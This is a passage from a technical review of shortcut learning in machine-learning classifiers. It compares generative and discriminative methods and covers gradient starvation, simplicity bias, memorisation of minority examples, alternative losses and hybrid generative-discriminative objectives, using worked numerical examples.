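| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight, so the penalty moves some of the weight to the spurious feature. A very strong penalty shrinks both weights, and reliance on the spurious feature falls only because the model hardly predicts anything.

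Bombari and Mondelli also proved that, when examples greatly outnumber features and the core features are uncorrelated with equal variance, the penalty that gives the lowest in-distribution error lies in the range where reliance on the spurious features still rises as the penalty increases. Tuning the penalty on ordinary held-out data will therefore leave some of that reliance in the model. This may partly explain why the much stronger penalty in the earlier CelebA experiment didn't raise worst-group accuracy, although that experiment used a deep network and the theorem is about linear regression.

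Removing the penalty from a large network may not remove its effect. Bombari and Mondelli proved that a model with a very wide layer of random features, even when trained without a penalty, makes nearly the same predictions as ridge regression with some positive λ. In one simulation with 2,000 examples, a model with a common activation function (tanh) behaved like ridge regression with a λ of about 0.05 and relied on the spurious features. With a nearly linear activation, the equivalent λ was about 0.005 and reliance was close to zero.

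### What linear discriminant analysis does with the same data

Linear discriminant analysis, which models each class as normal, instead computes its weights by multiplying the inverse of the covariance matrix by the difference between the class means. Because the features here are uncorrelated within each class, each feature's weight is the difference between its class means divided by its variance within a class.

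With unlimited data, the core feature's weight is 2/σ², because its class means differ by 2 and its variance is σ². The spurious feature's class means are 0.8B and −0.8B, and its variance is B² − (0.8B)² = 0.36B², so its weight is 1.6B/0.36B² = 4.44/B. The noise features get no weight because their means are the same in both classes.

At σ = 0.15 and B = 1, the spurious weight is 0.05 times the core weight, compared with 0.79 times in the max-margin example. The core feature gets the larger weight because it varies little within a class. The value of B does not affect the predictions, because a larger feature gets a proportionally smaller weight.

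Li and colleagues simulated logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis with 1,024 noise features of variance 0.36, repeating each run with 25 random seeds. The two methods had about the same in-distribution accuracy, but linear discriminant analysis was much more accurate on the minority groups, with essentially no gap between majority and minority accuracy. It gave the spurious feature almost no weight even with 16 training examples, whereas logistic regression gave it substantial weight until there were thousands of examples. Logistic regression also put more weight on the noise features, and it matched the average accuracy of linear discriminant analysis only by using the spurious feature.

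The result for 16 examples is surprising, because linear discriminant analysis can do very badly when features greatly outnumber examples. The covariance matrix is then not invertible, so the software has to use a workaround, and the choice of workaround could affect the result. A common one starts by dividing each feature by its standard deviation within the classes. By a rough calculation, this keeps the spurious weight at around 5% of the core weight even with 32 examples. Without the rescaling, inverting the matrix only in the directions where the sample varies would usually give the spurious feature more weight than the core one.

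Rescaling each feature separately also brings the method closer to naive Bayes. Li and colleagues chose linear discriminant analysis over naive Bayes because its predictions don't change when the data are rotated, but the rescaling removes that property. Some of the advantage with very few examples may therefore come from how the software scales the features rather than from modelling the inputs.

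### Which method wins under which conditions

To see how general the advantage was, Li and colleagues varied the size of the spurious feature and the variance of the noise, with 32 training examples and 1,024 features in total. For each combination, they recorded which method was more accurate in distribution and which was more accurate out of distribution. They call the resulting maps generalisation phase diagrams.

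With a lot of noise, linear discriminant analysis was better both in and out of distribution, because logistic regression overfitted. With little noise, logistic regression was better on both. In between, where there was some overfitting but the spurious feature was strong, logistic regression was better in distribution and linear discriminant analysis was better out of distribution. The opposite result was very rare.

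The worked example leads to the same conclusion for logistic regression. High noise variance lets the model memorise training examples with small weights, and a large B lets it use the shortcut with a small weight. Neither changes the weights that linear discriminant analysis would give the core and spurious features with unlimited data, apart from the change of units.

Li and colleagues also place five image and text benchmarks on the diagram. For example, they put Waterbirds in the region where the generative classifier wins on both measures and CelebA in the region where each method wins on one. They chose these positions after seeing how the classifiers performed, because nobody knows how to measure B or the noise variance in a photograph. So far, the diagram has been used only to describe these results, not to predict any.

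### When the core feature is less reliable

All the results so far used σ = 0.15. When Li and colleagues raised σ to 0.6, linear discriminant analysis became consistently worse than logistic regression, both in distribution and out of distribution. They attribute this to generative classifiers giving less weight to features that aren't consistently related to the label, which at σ = 0.6 include the core feature.

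The formulas agree, since the core weight falls from 89 to 5.6 while the spurious weight stays at 4.4. The ratio of spurious to core weight therefore rises from 0.05 to 0.8, about the same as in the 32-example max-margin solution. So even with few examples, linear discriminant analysis no longer has an advantage over the max-margin solution by this measure.

As the number of examples grows, logistic regression overtakes the normal model because only logistic regression has the correct form for these data. The spurious feature takes only two values. When it equals B, the true odds in favour of y = +1 are 9 to 1, which adds log 9 = 2.2 to the log odds. The normal model treats the feature as normally distributed, with a mean of 0.8B or −0.8B depending on y and a standard deviation of 0.6B. A value of B is then a third of a standard deviation from one mean and three standard deviations from the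 other. This gives odds of about 85 to 1, which adds 4.4 to the log odds, twice the correct amount.

Press and Wilson (1978) preferred discriminant analysis when both classes are normal with the same covariance matrix, and logistic regression when the data aren't normal. They noted that most applications include at least one qualitative variable.

The table gives the error rates at σ = 0.6 with unlimited data, calculated from the weights above.

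| Rule | Spurious weight divided by core weight (B = 1) | Majority error | Minority error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 0 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Optimal rule, which logistic regression learns | 0.40 | 1.0% | 16% | 2.5% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.80 | 0.1% | 37% | 3.8% |

The middle row is the most relevant to the generative remedy. A generative classifier that modelled these data perfectly, including the two-valued feature, would learn the optimal rule, but its minority error would still be more than three times that of a classifier using only the core feature. Better modelling can reduce the minority error from 37% to 16% but no further, because the spurious feature is informative in the training distribution, as it was in the earlier example with two yes-or-no features.

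At σ = 0.15 the optimal rule also uses the spurious feature, but this has almost no effect on its predictions, because a typical core value adds 89 to the log odds and the spurious feature can subtract at most 2.2. The claim that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts therefore needs a condition, since even an ideal one is safe only if the core feature is reliable enough to outweigh the spurious one in nearly every example. When the core feature is noisy, the optimal rule itself relies on the spurious one, so that reliance isn't a failure of training. This is why Nagarajan and colleagues restricted their analysis to core features that determine the label completely.

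A rule that is best for the worst group has to give up some average accuracy. An appendix to *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) illustrates this with one core and one spurious feature, both with normal noise. The best linear rule for the majority gives the spurious feature a positive weight, and the best one for the minority gives it a negative weight of the same size. A single rule for both groups has the lowest worst-group error when this weight is zero. Neither training method would arrive at that weight from a sample that is 90% majority, so someone has to know or find out that the feature is spurious.

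### A comparison with neural networks of similar size

Linear methods may be a poor guide to neural networks, and a later experiment with networks had the opposite result. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (*Generative vs Discriminative?*, 2026) trained a discriminative network with 17,410 parameters and a generative one with 18,440 on a similar task. The generative network was a MADE, a density model that predicts each feature's mean and standard deviation in turn from the label and the features before it. Both networks had two hidden layers of 128 units and used the same optimiser, learning rate and stopping rule.

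The spurious feature again agreed with the label 90% of the time. The discriminative network learned a nearly straight boundary that followed the core feature. The density model learned a curved boundary that favoured the majority groups, and it failed in tests without the spurious feature. The discriminative network had higher overall and worst-group accuracy at every training size tested, and more data didn't fully correct the density model.

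As they increased the number of noise features from 2 to 64, the density model's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the discriminative network's accuracy fell very little. Making the core feature more informative helped the discriminative network but barely affected the density model. Two small transformers, one discriminative and one generative, showed the same pattern, as did the group's experiments on text.

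Kasa and colleagues also object to comparing linear discriminant analysis with logistic regression. Linear discriminant analysis has an exact formula for its weights, which they say gives it a built-in advantage on data that match its assumptions. Logistic regression is fitted step by step and may end up with a poor boundary when there are many features and few examples. A difference between the two methods could therefore come from the fitting procedure rather than the objective.

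The point about procedures is fair, and the workaround for the missing inverse is another example of it. The point about matching assumptions is weaker, because Li and colleagues' spurious feature has two values and so isn't normally distributed. At σ = 0.6, this put linear discriminant analysis at a disadvantage.

The density model in the new experiment has much the same mismatch. Within each class, 90% of the spurious values lie around one centre and 10% around the opposite one. The model describes them with a single bell curve, and no other feature reveals which centre an example belongs to. The model will therefore tend to overstate the evidence from the spurious feature, as linear discriminant analysis does. The discriminative network is flexible enough to learn that this evidence never favours one class by more than 9 to 1. Matching the number of parameters does not fix the density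 model's mismatch. A density model that could fit two bell curves to the spurious feature would better test the generative objective itself.

The two set-ups differ in other ways too.

| | Li and colleagues | Kasa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative model | Logistic regression | Neural network or transformer |
| Generative model | Linear discriminant analysis | Neural density model or transformer |
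| Spurious feature within a class | Two exact values | Normal noise around two values |
| Noise features | About 1,000 | 2 to 64 |
| End of training | Approaches the max-margin solution | Stops when validation accuracy no longer improves |

Two of these differences would help the discriminative model in the second experiment. With only a few noise features, it has much less scope to memorise training examples. Stopping early also keeps it from reaching the point where it fits every minority example and the max-margin argument applies. In Li and colleagues' diagrams, logistic regression was better on both measures when there was little noise, so the main version of the second experiment, which has two noise features, may not conflict with their results.

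The results with more noise features conflict. In Li and colleagues' simulations, more noise favoured the generative method, but here it reduced accuracy almost to chance. The single bell curve describes the noise features correctly, so it can't explain the drop. These features have the same distribution in both classes, so a well-fitted density model would give them the same probability under either label and they would cancel out. The network must therefore have learned differences between the classes that weren't there, and small errors like these add up over many features, as they do for the independence rule.

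A flexible network has more ways to make such errors than a linear method. If that is the cause, the experiment shows that a neural density model can be hard to fit well even on simple data. This is a practical problem for the generative remedy, but it is different from shortcut learning. Fitting linear discriminant analysis to the same data would help distinguish the two problems.

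## How gradient training settles on the easiest feature

The max-margin argument describes the classifier that logistic regression approaches after very long training. Developers usually stop training a network much sooner, when it may have learned some features well and others hardly at all.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would reduce the loss. In a two-class task, let z be the network's score for the correct label and p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) the probability it gives that label. For any weight w, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, −log p, is:

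−(1 − p) × ∂z/∂w

The first factor, 1 − p, is the example's remaining error, and it multiplies the gradient for every weight in the network. The second factor is the effect of w on the score.

| Probability of the correct label | Loss | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If a weight's effect on the score stays the same, its gradient is one fortieth as large when the network assigns the correct label a probability of 0.99 as when it assigns 0.6. This is true whichever feature raised the probability. Once a network confidently labels a cow correctly because of the grass, that photograph hardly changes the weights that respond to the cow's shape.

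Suppose 100 training examples have a core feature that always matches the label and a spurious feature that matches it in 95 of them, both with values of +1 and −1. Let p be the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Before training, p is 0.5 for every example, so the gradient for the core weight, which is the sum of the errors 1 − p, is 50. If the network then learned only the spurious feature, p would settle at 0.95 for the 95 examples where that feature matches the label and at 0.05 for the other five. The gradient for the core weight would be 95 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.95 = 9.5, half of it from those five examples, which is enough to keep learning the core feature. But if the network also memorised the five examples, it could raise p to 0.99 for all 100, and the gradient would fall to 1.

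### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and suggested it as a reason networks generalise well. Networks learn mainly frequent features and not the quirks of individual examples, but they also miss informative features that are rare.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this preference for the easiest feature in *Gradient Starvation*, using two crescents of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a small network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then moved the points slightly, so that a line could just separate them. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to some of the points. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser didn't change this.

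They formally define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens with cross-entropy loss when two features differ in strength and overlap slightly in the examples they help to classify. The proof covers two-class problems and very wide networks, whose outputs change almost linearly with their weights.

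Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large scores:

loss = log(1 + e^(−z)) + (λ/2) z²

With λ = 0.1, the loss for one example is lowest at a score of about 1.6, or a probability of 0.84. Above that score, the gradient changes sign, so training lowers the score. Training can therefore no longer reduce the loss to zero by using an easy feature to make the network ever more confident.

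The researchers tested this by training networks to separate coloured digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour usually matched the label in training, but only 10% of the time in testing. The penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. The networks trained with and without the penalty had both learned colour, since each scored 9.4% on test images that contained colour but no digit. The penalised network was less confident about colour, so the digit's shape could outweigh it.

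This result is weaker evidence about starvation than it looks. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape predicted the label only 75% of the time in training. Colour predicted it 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the part of the training set. Even an ideal classifier for those data would follow colour when the two disagreed. The penalised network had lower training accuracy because it followed shape. The researchers also chose its settings using the test distribution, as is standard for this task.

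On CelebA, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The version used here had a separate penalty strength and target score for each class. The worst group, blond men, belongs to the rarer class, so part of the gain may come from making the network more likely to predict "blond" rather than from better features.

Gradient starvation isn't always harmful. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that ignoring weaker features can protect a network from overfitting if the dominant feature also predicts the label in the test data.

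### Simplicity bias

In the coloured digits, the spurious feature was both easier to learn and more predictive. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) separated the two properties in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They stacked a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car in one class, and a one above a truck in the other, so either half identifies the class. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy, so the photographs weren't too hard to learn.

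Each test image combined a digit with a photograph. Randomly swapping one of these halves among the images showed which half a network used. In each of four standard image networks, swapping the digits shuffled the scores between the classes, while swapping the photographs left the scores essentially unchanged. Each network had therefore ignored the photographs.

In artificial data, a feature's simplicity can be defined exactly as the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to get the best accuracy from it. One dataset had a feature that needed one piece and was 95% predictive, and many others that needed six pieces and were 100% predictive. Networks trained on it relied entirely on the simple feature and reached about 95% test accuracy. Without that feature, the same kind of network reached 100%. Changing the learning rate, batch size and other settings didn't help, and neither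 ensembles nor adversarial training (training on deliberately altered inputs) removed the bias in the datasets tested.

Their theorem also shows that the effect isn't specific to cross-entropy, because it uses the hinge loss, which stops changing once an example's score passes a threshold. A network with one hidden layer still learns a linear feature and almost ignores an equally predictive one that needs a nonlinear boundary. Using both features would have given a larger margin, so a general preference for large margins can't explain this result. However, training may instead increase the margin between the network's internal representations, which can be large even when the margin between the inputs is small.

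Simplicity is harder to define for ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data for this reason, and they give a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer.

### Availability against predictiveness

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) trained models on data with two features. They varied how well each feature predicts the label separately from how easily a model can extract it, which they call its availability. They made a feature more available by multiplying it by a larger constant, and less available by passing it through layers of a random network. They compared each trained model with the best possible classifier, which makes some use of both features.

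When two features were equally predictive, the networks favoured the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they favoured the more available feature even though it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks, and stronger in networks with a nonlinear activation function than in linear ones. In images of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape was one of the two features, an 18-layer network relied too much on the larger shape.

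Hermann and colleagues' linear models were relatively unbiased, which seems to contradict the Gaussian task, where enlarging the spurious feature made logistic regression rely on it. Memorisation probably explains the difference. Their inputs had 100 dimensions but contained only the two features, with no noise specific to each example, and the classes overlapped. A linear model therefore couldn't memorise the exceptions, and rescaling a feature only rescaled its weight.

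In photographs from Waterbirds, making the background smaller or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds in unexpected settings, so availability seems to matter outside artificial data too.

Availability explains little if the only way to measure it is to see which features networks learn. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes that availability is hard to define uniquely. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, propose measuring how closely a set of labels aligns with the directions in which a network learns fastest. By this measure, shortcut labels were more available than the true labels on Waterbirds and CelebA. However, the researchers had found the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the comparison is partly circular. Their test on handwritten digits is cleaner because they chose the shortcut themselves, a patch in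 the corner of the image. Enlarging the patch made it more available.

### Gradient norms in a generative classifier

If a shrinking gradient causes the problem, a loss whose gradient doesn't shrink might avoid it. Li and colleagues looked for this difference on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Their minority group was toxic comments about Black people. During training, they averaged the size of the examples' gradients separately for the majority and the minority. To compare models, they divided each average by the majority's value at epoch 5 (an epoch is one pass through the data).

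In the discriminative model, the majority group's gradient quickly fell towards zero, while the minority group's started high and then also fell. In the generative model, the two groups had similar gradients throughout training, and these rose slightly.

The discriminative half of this result fits the starvation account well. The generative half is harder to interpret, because a generative model's gradients can stay large after it has finished learning. For example, if a model correctly predicts that a biased coin has a 70% chance of landing heads, the gradient with respect to its score has size 0.3 after heads and size 0.7 in the opposite direction after tails. These gradients cancel on average, so the model has nothing left to learn, but their average size is 0.42. Words are also unpredictable, so a language model's gradients would remain large for the same reason. Li and colleagues note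 that the gradient for a single example doesn't reach zero, because the model could always make that example more likely.

The measurement also doesn't separate what the model learns about toxicity from what it learns about grammar or common phrases. Predicting the text without the label should also provide a lasting gradient, but adding that task to a discriminative model didn't improve Li and colleagues' results. A more direct test would measure only the part of the gradient that changes the difference between log p(x | toxic) and log p(x | not toxic), and whether that part strengthens the core features.

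### Changing the loss without modelling the inputs

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that models learn shortcuts because cross-entropy favors large margins. In their linear task, the core feature equals the label exactly, while the spurious feature is ten times larger and agrees with the label 90% of the time. They trained logistic regression on 1,000 examples with 300 features. It fitted every training example, but even after 50,000 epochs its accuracy was below 40% on data in which the spurious feature usually disagreed with the label.

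This model had fewer weights than examples, so the failure can occur even in a model too small to memorise every example. But the model must still be large enough to memorise the minority examples. Here there were only about 100 of them and 298 noise features, and the accompanying theorem assumes that the number of features is large compared with the number of minority examples.

Cross-entropy falls whenever an example's score for its correct label rises, so it can approach zero while majority examples have much higher scores than minority ones. A classifier that used only the core feature would give every example the same score. Puli and colleagues proved that no other linear classifier for this task does so when there are more examples than features. They therefore looked for losses that are lowest when all scores are equal.

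The researchers tested four loss functions. The first uses spectral decoupling, which they justify by its tendency to encourage equal scores across examples rather than by gradient starvation. The second adds a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the squared score. The third shrinks large scores before applying cross-entropy, and the fourth matches cross-entropy until the score reaches a threshold, then rises again. None of them models the inputs. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, first with settings chosen using group labels and then with settings chosen without them.

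| Loss | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
| Logarithmic penalty | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| Shrunken scores | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| Rising after a threshold | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |

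All four losses beat ordinary cross-entropy in every comparison, but each average comes from only two runs. The new losses also had separate settings for each class, which again may account for some of the gain on CelebA. The size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. Spectral decoupling gained 43 points on CelebA in Pezeshki and colleagues' experiment but fewer than 9 here, where the researchers tuned the learning rate and weight decay of ordinary training to improve results on the worst group.

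Equal scores don't guarantee that a larger model has learned the core feature. In the earlier case with 32 training examples, memorising gave each one a score of exactly 1, but the classifier was right on only 54% of new minority examples. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that larger models have many equal-score solutions, and they rely on weight decay to choose among them.

Lim and colleagues raise another objection. They studied linear networks trained with squared error, which penalises scores above the target as well as below it. Their examples form clusters, some containing far more examples than others. If the cluster centres are at right angles and one unit from the origin, and every cluster has variance σ² in each direction, the direction of a cluster containing a fraction π of the data gets a weight of size:

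π / (σ² + π)

With σ² = 0.01, a cluster with 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.98 and one with 5% gets 0.83. With σ² = 0.5, the weights fall to 0.47 and 0.09. So when examples vary a lot within clusters, a linear network depends mostly on the directions that suit the majority, even though this loss doesn't keep falling as margins grow. Lim and colleagues also proved that as the penalty in spectral decoupling grows without limit, the relative weights approach those from squared error.

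The two theories make different assumptions about the core feature. In Puli and colleagues' theory, the core feature does not vary within a class, so a linear classifier can give every example the same score. This is impossible in Lim and colleagues' data. Their result about the penalty also concerns an extreme setting, so a moderate penalty could still help, as it did in the experiments above.

### Memorising the exceptions

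In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) tested the role of memorisation by training a model on the same shortcut with and without noise specific to each example. In both cases, the model learned the spurious feature first. Without the noise, it could reduce the loss on the minority examples only by using the core feature, and it eventually classified new examples from both groups correctly. With the noise, it memorised the minority examples and continued to rely on the shortcut. This matches the 100-example calculation above, in which the gradient for the core weight nearly disappeared only after the network had fitted the five exceptions.

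One proposed remedy, memorisation-aware training, uses predictions for each example from a network that wasn't trained on it. The method trains two networks on different halves of the data, and each predicts the labels of the other half. During the main training run, it adds the logarithms of these held-out probabilities, after a calibration step, to the new network's scores.

Suppose the held-out network relies on a shortcut and gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for a majority example and 0.1 for a minority one. The adjustment adds 2.2 to the new network's score for the correct label on the majority example and subtracts 2.2 on the minority one. To reach a probability of 0.99 on both, the new network must produce scores of 2.4 and 6.8 before the adjustment. It can't do this with the shortcut alone, because the shortcut lowers the correct label's score on the minority example.

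With group labels for choosing a model, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 90.5% on CelebA and from 72.6% to 88.1% on Waterbirds. Without those labels, it raised accuracy from 54.3% to 89.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 88.1% on Waterbirds, but by less than one point on CivilComments. The method is still discriminative, but it assumes that whatever the held-out networks learn easily is likely to be spurious. If those networks fail on some examples because the labels are wrong, the method will give the mislabeled examples extra weight.

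Other researchers have looked for memorisation inside networks. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) disabled up to three channels (groups of weights that each detect one pattern) in a network trained on Waterbirds. Training accuracy changed by up to 12 points in the minority groups, but by at most about 2 points in the majority groups. *FairDropout* (2025) builds on a method originally developed to locate memorised examples with wrong labels, and uses it to improve accuracy on minority groups.

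The figures from You and colleagues also suggest that memorisation was only part of the problem in their network, which failed to fit many of the minority training examples. It correctly labelled just 48% and 70% of the training examples in the two minority groups, and 36% and 57% of the test examples. A network that had memorised the minority would have got nearly all the training examples right, as Sagawa and colleagues' CelebA network did.

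### The loss, the optimiser and the data

On CelebA, Puli and colleagues trained with the same cross-entropy loss under two combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and got worst-group accuracies about 20 points apart. They suggest that large values of both prevent the margins from growing. Changing the loss added another 7 to 10 points to the better result. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ordinary network on data cut down to equal groups and reached 84.9%, slightly above the best of the new losses. These experiments differ too much for the gains to be added together, but they make it hard to blame discriminative training itself. The data make the shortcut useful and provide noise that a network can use to memorise exceptions, while the loss and the optimiser affect how far it exploits both.

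Shah and colleagues' stacked images are a harder case, because the digit matches the label in every training example. There are no exceptions to reweight or memorise, and a network could give the correct label the same score on every image using the digit alone, so even a margin-controlling loss wouldn't necessarily make it learn the photographs. A fully generative classifier would have to model the photographs, since they make up half of each image. If the digit and the photograph disagreed at test time, its answer would depend on which half's probability dropped more under the label that didn't match it.

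## Adding a generative term to the training objective

Adding a generative term to the loss would also force a network to model the photographs in those stacked images. Whether the network would use them to predict the label depends on how the two parts of the objective are connected. Researchers worked out most of the theory in the 2000s, using models much simpler than today's networks.

### Blending two objectives

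Bouchard and Triggs (2004), in *The Tradeoff Between Generative and Discriminative Classifiers*, started from a generative classifier whose density model is inexact. Its discriminative counterpart has a lower error with unlimited data, but its estimates vary more from sample to sample. To get a compromise, they maximised a weighted sum:

λ log p(x, y) + (1 − λ) log p(y|x)

Because log p(x, y) is log p(y|x) + log p(x), this is the same as:

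log p(y|x) + λ log p(x)

This is the hybrid objective introduced earlier, with λ in place of α. Bouchard and Triggs found that a value between 0 and 1 was often best, in theory and on real data.

When the discriminative and generative terms come from one joint model, the parameters that describe the inputs also determine the label. In linear discriminant analysis, for instance, the class means affect both how probable an input is and where the decision boundary lies. Neural networks don't usually have this property.

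Minka (2005), in *Discriminative models, not discriminative training*, showed what happens without it. He argued that a probabilistic model has only one correct likelihood, so people who change the training objective are really changing the model. The new model has two sets of parameters, θ for the label and θ′ for the inputs:

q(x, y) = p(y|x, θ) p(x|θ′)

If the prior treats the two sets as independent, the quantity to maximise splits into two parts:

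[log p(θ) + Σ log p(y|x, θ)] + [log p(θ′) + Σ log p(x|θ′)]

The two bracketed terms share no parameters, so modelling the inputs doesn't change the best θ. A developer could train an excellent image generator alongside a separate classifier, add their losses in any proportion, and get the same classifier as without the generator.

Most hybrid networks have shared layers followed by one output layer for the label and another for the image. The generative term changes the shared layers but not the label layer, which can still rely entirely on a spurious feature such as gender.

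Lasserre, Bishop and Minka (2006), in *Principled Hybrids of Generative and Discriminative Models*, made the strength of the connection adjustable. They kept two sets of parameters but used a prior that penalises the distance between them, which adds this term to the quantity to maximise:

−‖θ − θ′‖² / (2σ²)

When σ is close to zero, the two sets have to be equal and the model is fully generative. When σ is very large, they are independent and the model is discriminative. For convenience, σ can be written as (t/(1 − t))², where t runs from 0 at the generative end to 1 at the discriminative end.

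Suppose fitting the labels alone would give a single weight the value 2, fitting the inputs alone would give it the value 0, and the inputs provide 100 times as much evidence. The loss could then be 2(θ − 2)² + 200θ′² + (θ − θ′)²/(2σ²). Minimizing it gives the following values for the classifier's weight, θ.

| t | σ | Classifier's weight θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
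| 0.5 | 1 | 1.60 |
| 0.7 | 5.4 | 1.98 |
| 0.9 | 81 | 2.00 |

Most of the change happens between 0.3 and 0.5, so a setting halfway along the scale doesn't produce a classifier halfway between the extremes.

### Experiments with few labels

A longer paper on the same method, *Generative or Discriminative? Getting the Best of Both Worlds* (Bishop and Lasserre, 2007), describes two experiments. The first used artificial data with two classes of 200 points each, both stretched horizontally. Only two points in each class had labels. The model used a round distribution for each class, which did not match the data.

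At the generative end of the range, the boundary was at right angles to the correct one, presumably because two round shapes cover a wide cloud of points best when they lie side by side. At the discriminative end, the model used only the four labelled points and missed the shape of the classes. Accuracy over ten runs was highest between the two ends.

The second experiment used photographs of eight kinds of object, such as cows, faces and motorbikes. Of the 400 training photographs, 40 had labels, both for the whole image and for individual patches. An intermediate setting was again the most accurate on 800 test photographs.

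Bishop and Lasserre point out that if the density model were exactly right, loosening the connection could only make the results worse. Discriminative training helps only when the model is wrong, as it was with the round shapes. The generative term's main advantage is that it can use unlabelled data. In the photograph experiment, it used 360 images that the label loss couldn't. In most experiments on spurious features, every training example has a label, so the generative term adds no new examples and may help less.

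A generative term could also make a spurious feature more influential. In the artificial data, the points varied most in the horizontal direction, which had nothing to do with the label, and the generative model split them along it. Similarly, if photographs vary most in their backgrounds, a generative model could split them by background.

Druck, Pal and colleagues ran a broader comparison on six text tasks in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Hybrid Generative/Discriminative Methods* (2007). For each task, they used two sizes of labelled set, with 5 to 25 labelled examples per class, and up to 5,000 unlabelled examples.

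| Method | Mean accuracy | Tests in which it beat its label-only version |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative classifier, labels only | 60.9% | |
| Coupled parameters | 64.0% | 6 of 12 |
| Weighted blend, one set of parameters | 66.1% | 12 of 12 |
| Naive Bayes, labels only | 47.9% | |
| Naive Bayes with unlabelled text | 43.9% | 7 of 12 |

The researchers chose the settings that gave the best test accuracy, so these figures show the methods' potential rather than what a user should expect. Still, the naive Bayes results show how much a poor model of the inputs can reduce accuracy. In a task that involved finding names in text, with ten labelled examples per class, adding unlabelled text reduced naive Bayes's accuracy from 26.1% to 2.6%.

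Druck and colleagues also listed the words whose influence changed most when they added the generative term. One task was to sort newsgroup messages into four groups: real aviation, simulated aviation, real cars and simulated car racing. For each word, they calculated the probability that a message containing only that word was about real aviation. Adding the generative term raised this probability for "airspeed" from 0.25, which is chance level with four classes, to 0.37.

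They present such changes as a sign that the term strengthens useful words that are hard to learn from a few labels. But the term seems to have strengthened spurious features as well as core ones. The same list contains "stephenames", apparently the name of someone who posted messages, which rose from 0.26 to 0.36. "Font" and "printable", which look like remnants of message formatting, fell from 0.25 to 0.16 and 0.19 respectively. These words may predict the label well within this collection, but there is no reason to expect them to work elsewhere.

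### When p(x) helps to predict the label

Whether a model of the inputs can help at all may depend on whether the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs. Schölkopf and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, call the first case causal learning and the second anticausal learning. Estimating house prices from features of the neighbourhood is causal, because the features affect the price, while diagnosing breast cancer from laboratory measurements is anticausal, because the disease affects the measurements.

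The argument assumes that the distribution of a cause contains no information about the mechanism that turns it into an effect. In causal learning, p(x) is the distribution of the cause and p(y|x) is the mechanism, so learning more about which neighbourhoods exist doesn't help to work out how a neighbourhood affects prices.

In anticausal learning, the label causes the input, so the two unrelated parts are p(y) and p(x|y). Both p(x) and p(y|x) can be calculated from these parts, the first by summing p(x|y) p(y) over the labels and the second by Bayes' rule, so they can share information. Suppose a blood measurement is normally distributed around 0 in healthy people and around 4 in people with a disease, with the same spread, and the two groups are equally common. Unlabelled measurements then form two humps, and the best boundary is halfway between them, at 2. Labels are needed only to identify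 which hump is the disease group, and a few would be enough. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) says only that unlabelled data can help in principle.

Schölkopf and colleagues tested the idea on datasets with numerical labels. They had to decide the causal direction of each dataset themselves, so the results depend partly on their judgement. Unlabelled inputs reduced the error in all seven datasets that they classed as anticausal or affected by a common cause (p = 0.0156, the lowest value their test can give with seven datasets). In nine causal datasets, unlabelled inputs usually made little improvement (p = 0.65). *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) reports the same pattern in language tasks, based on a decipherment experiment and a review of earlier studies.

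Many image tasks are anticausal in this sense. For example, the kind of animal in front of the camera affects the pixels. The argument therefore gives some reason to expect a generative term to help with images, but it doesn't imply that the term will favour core features.

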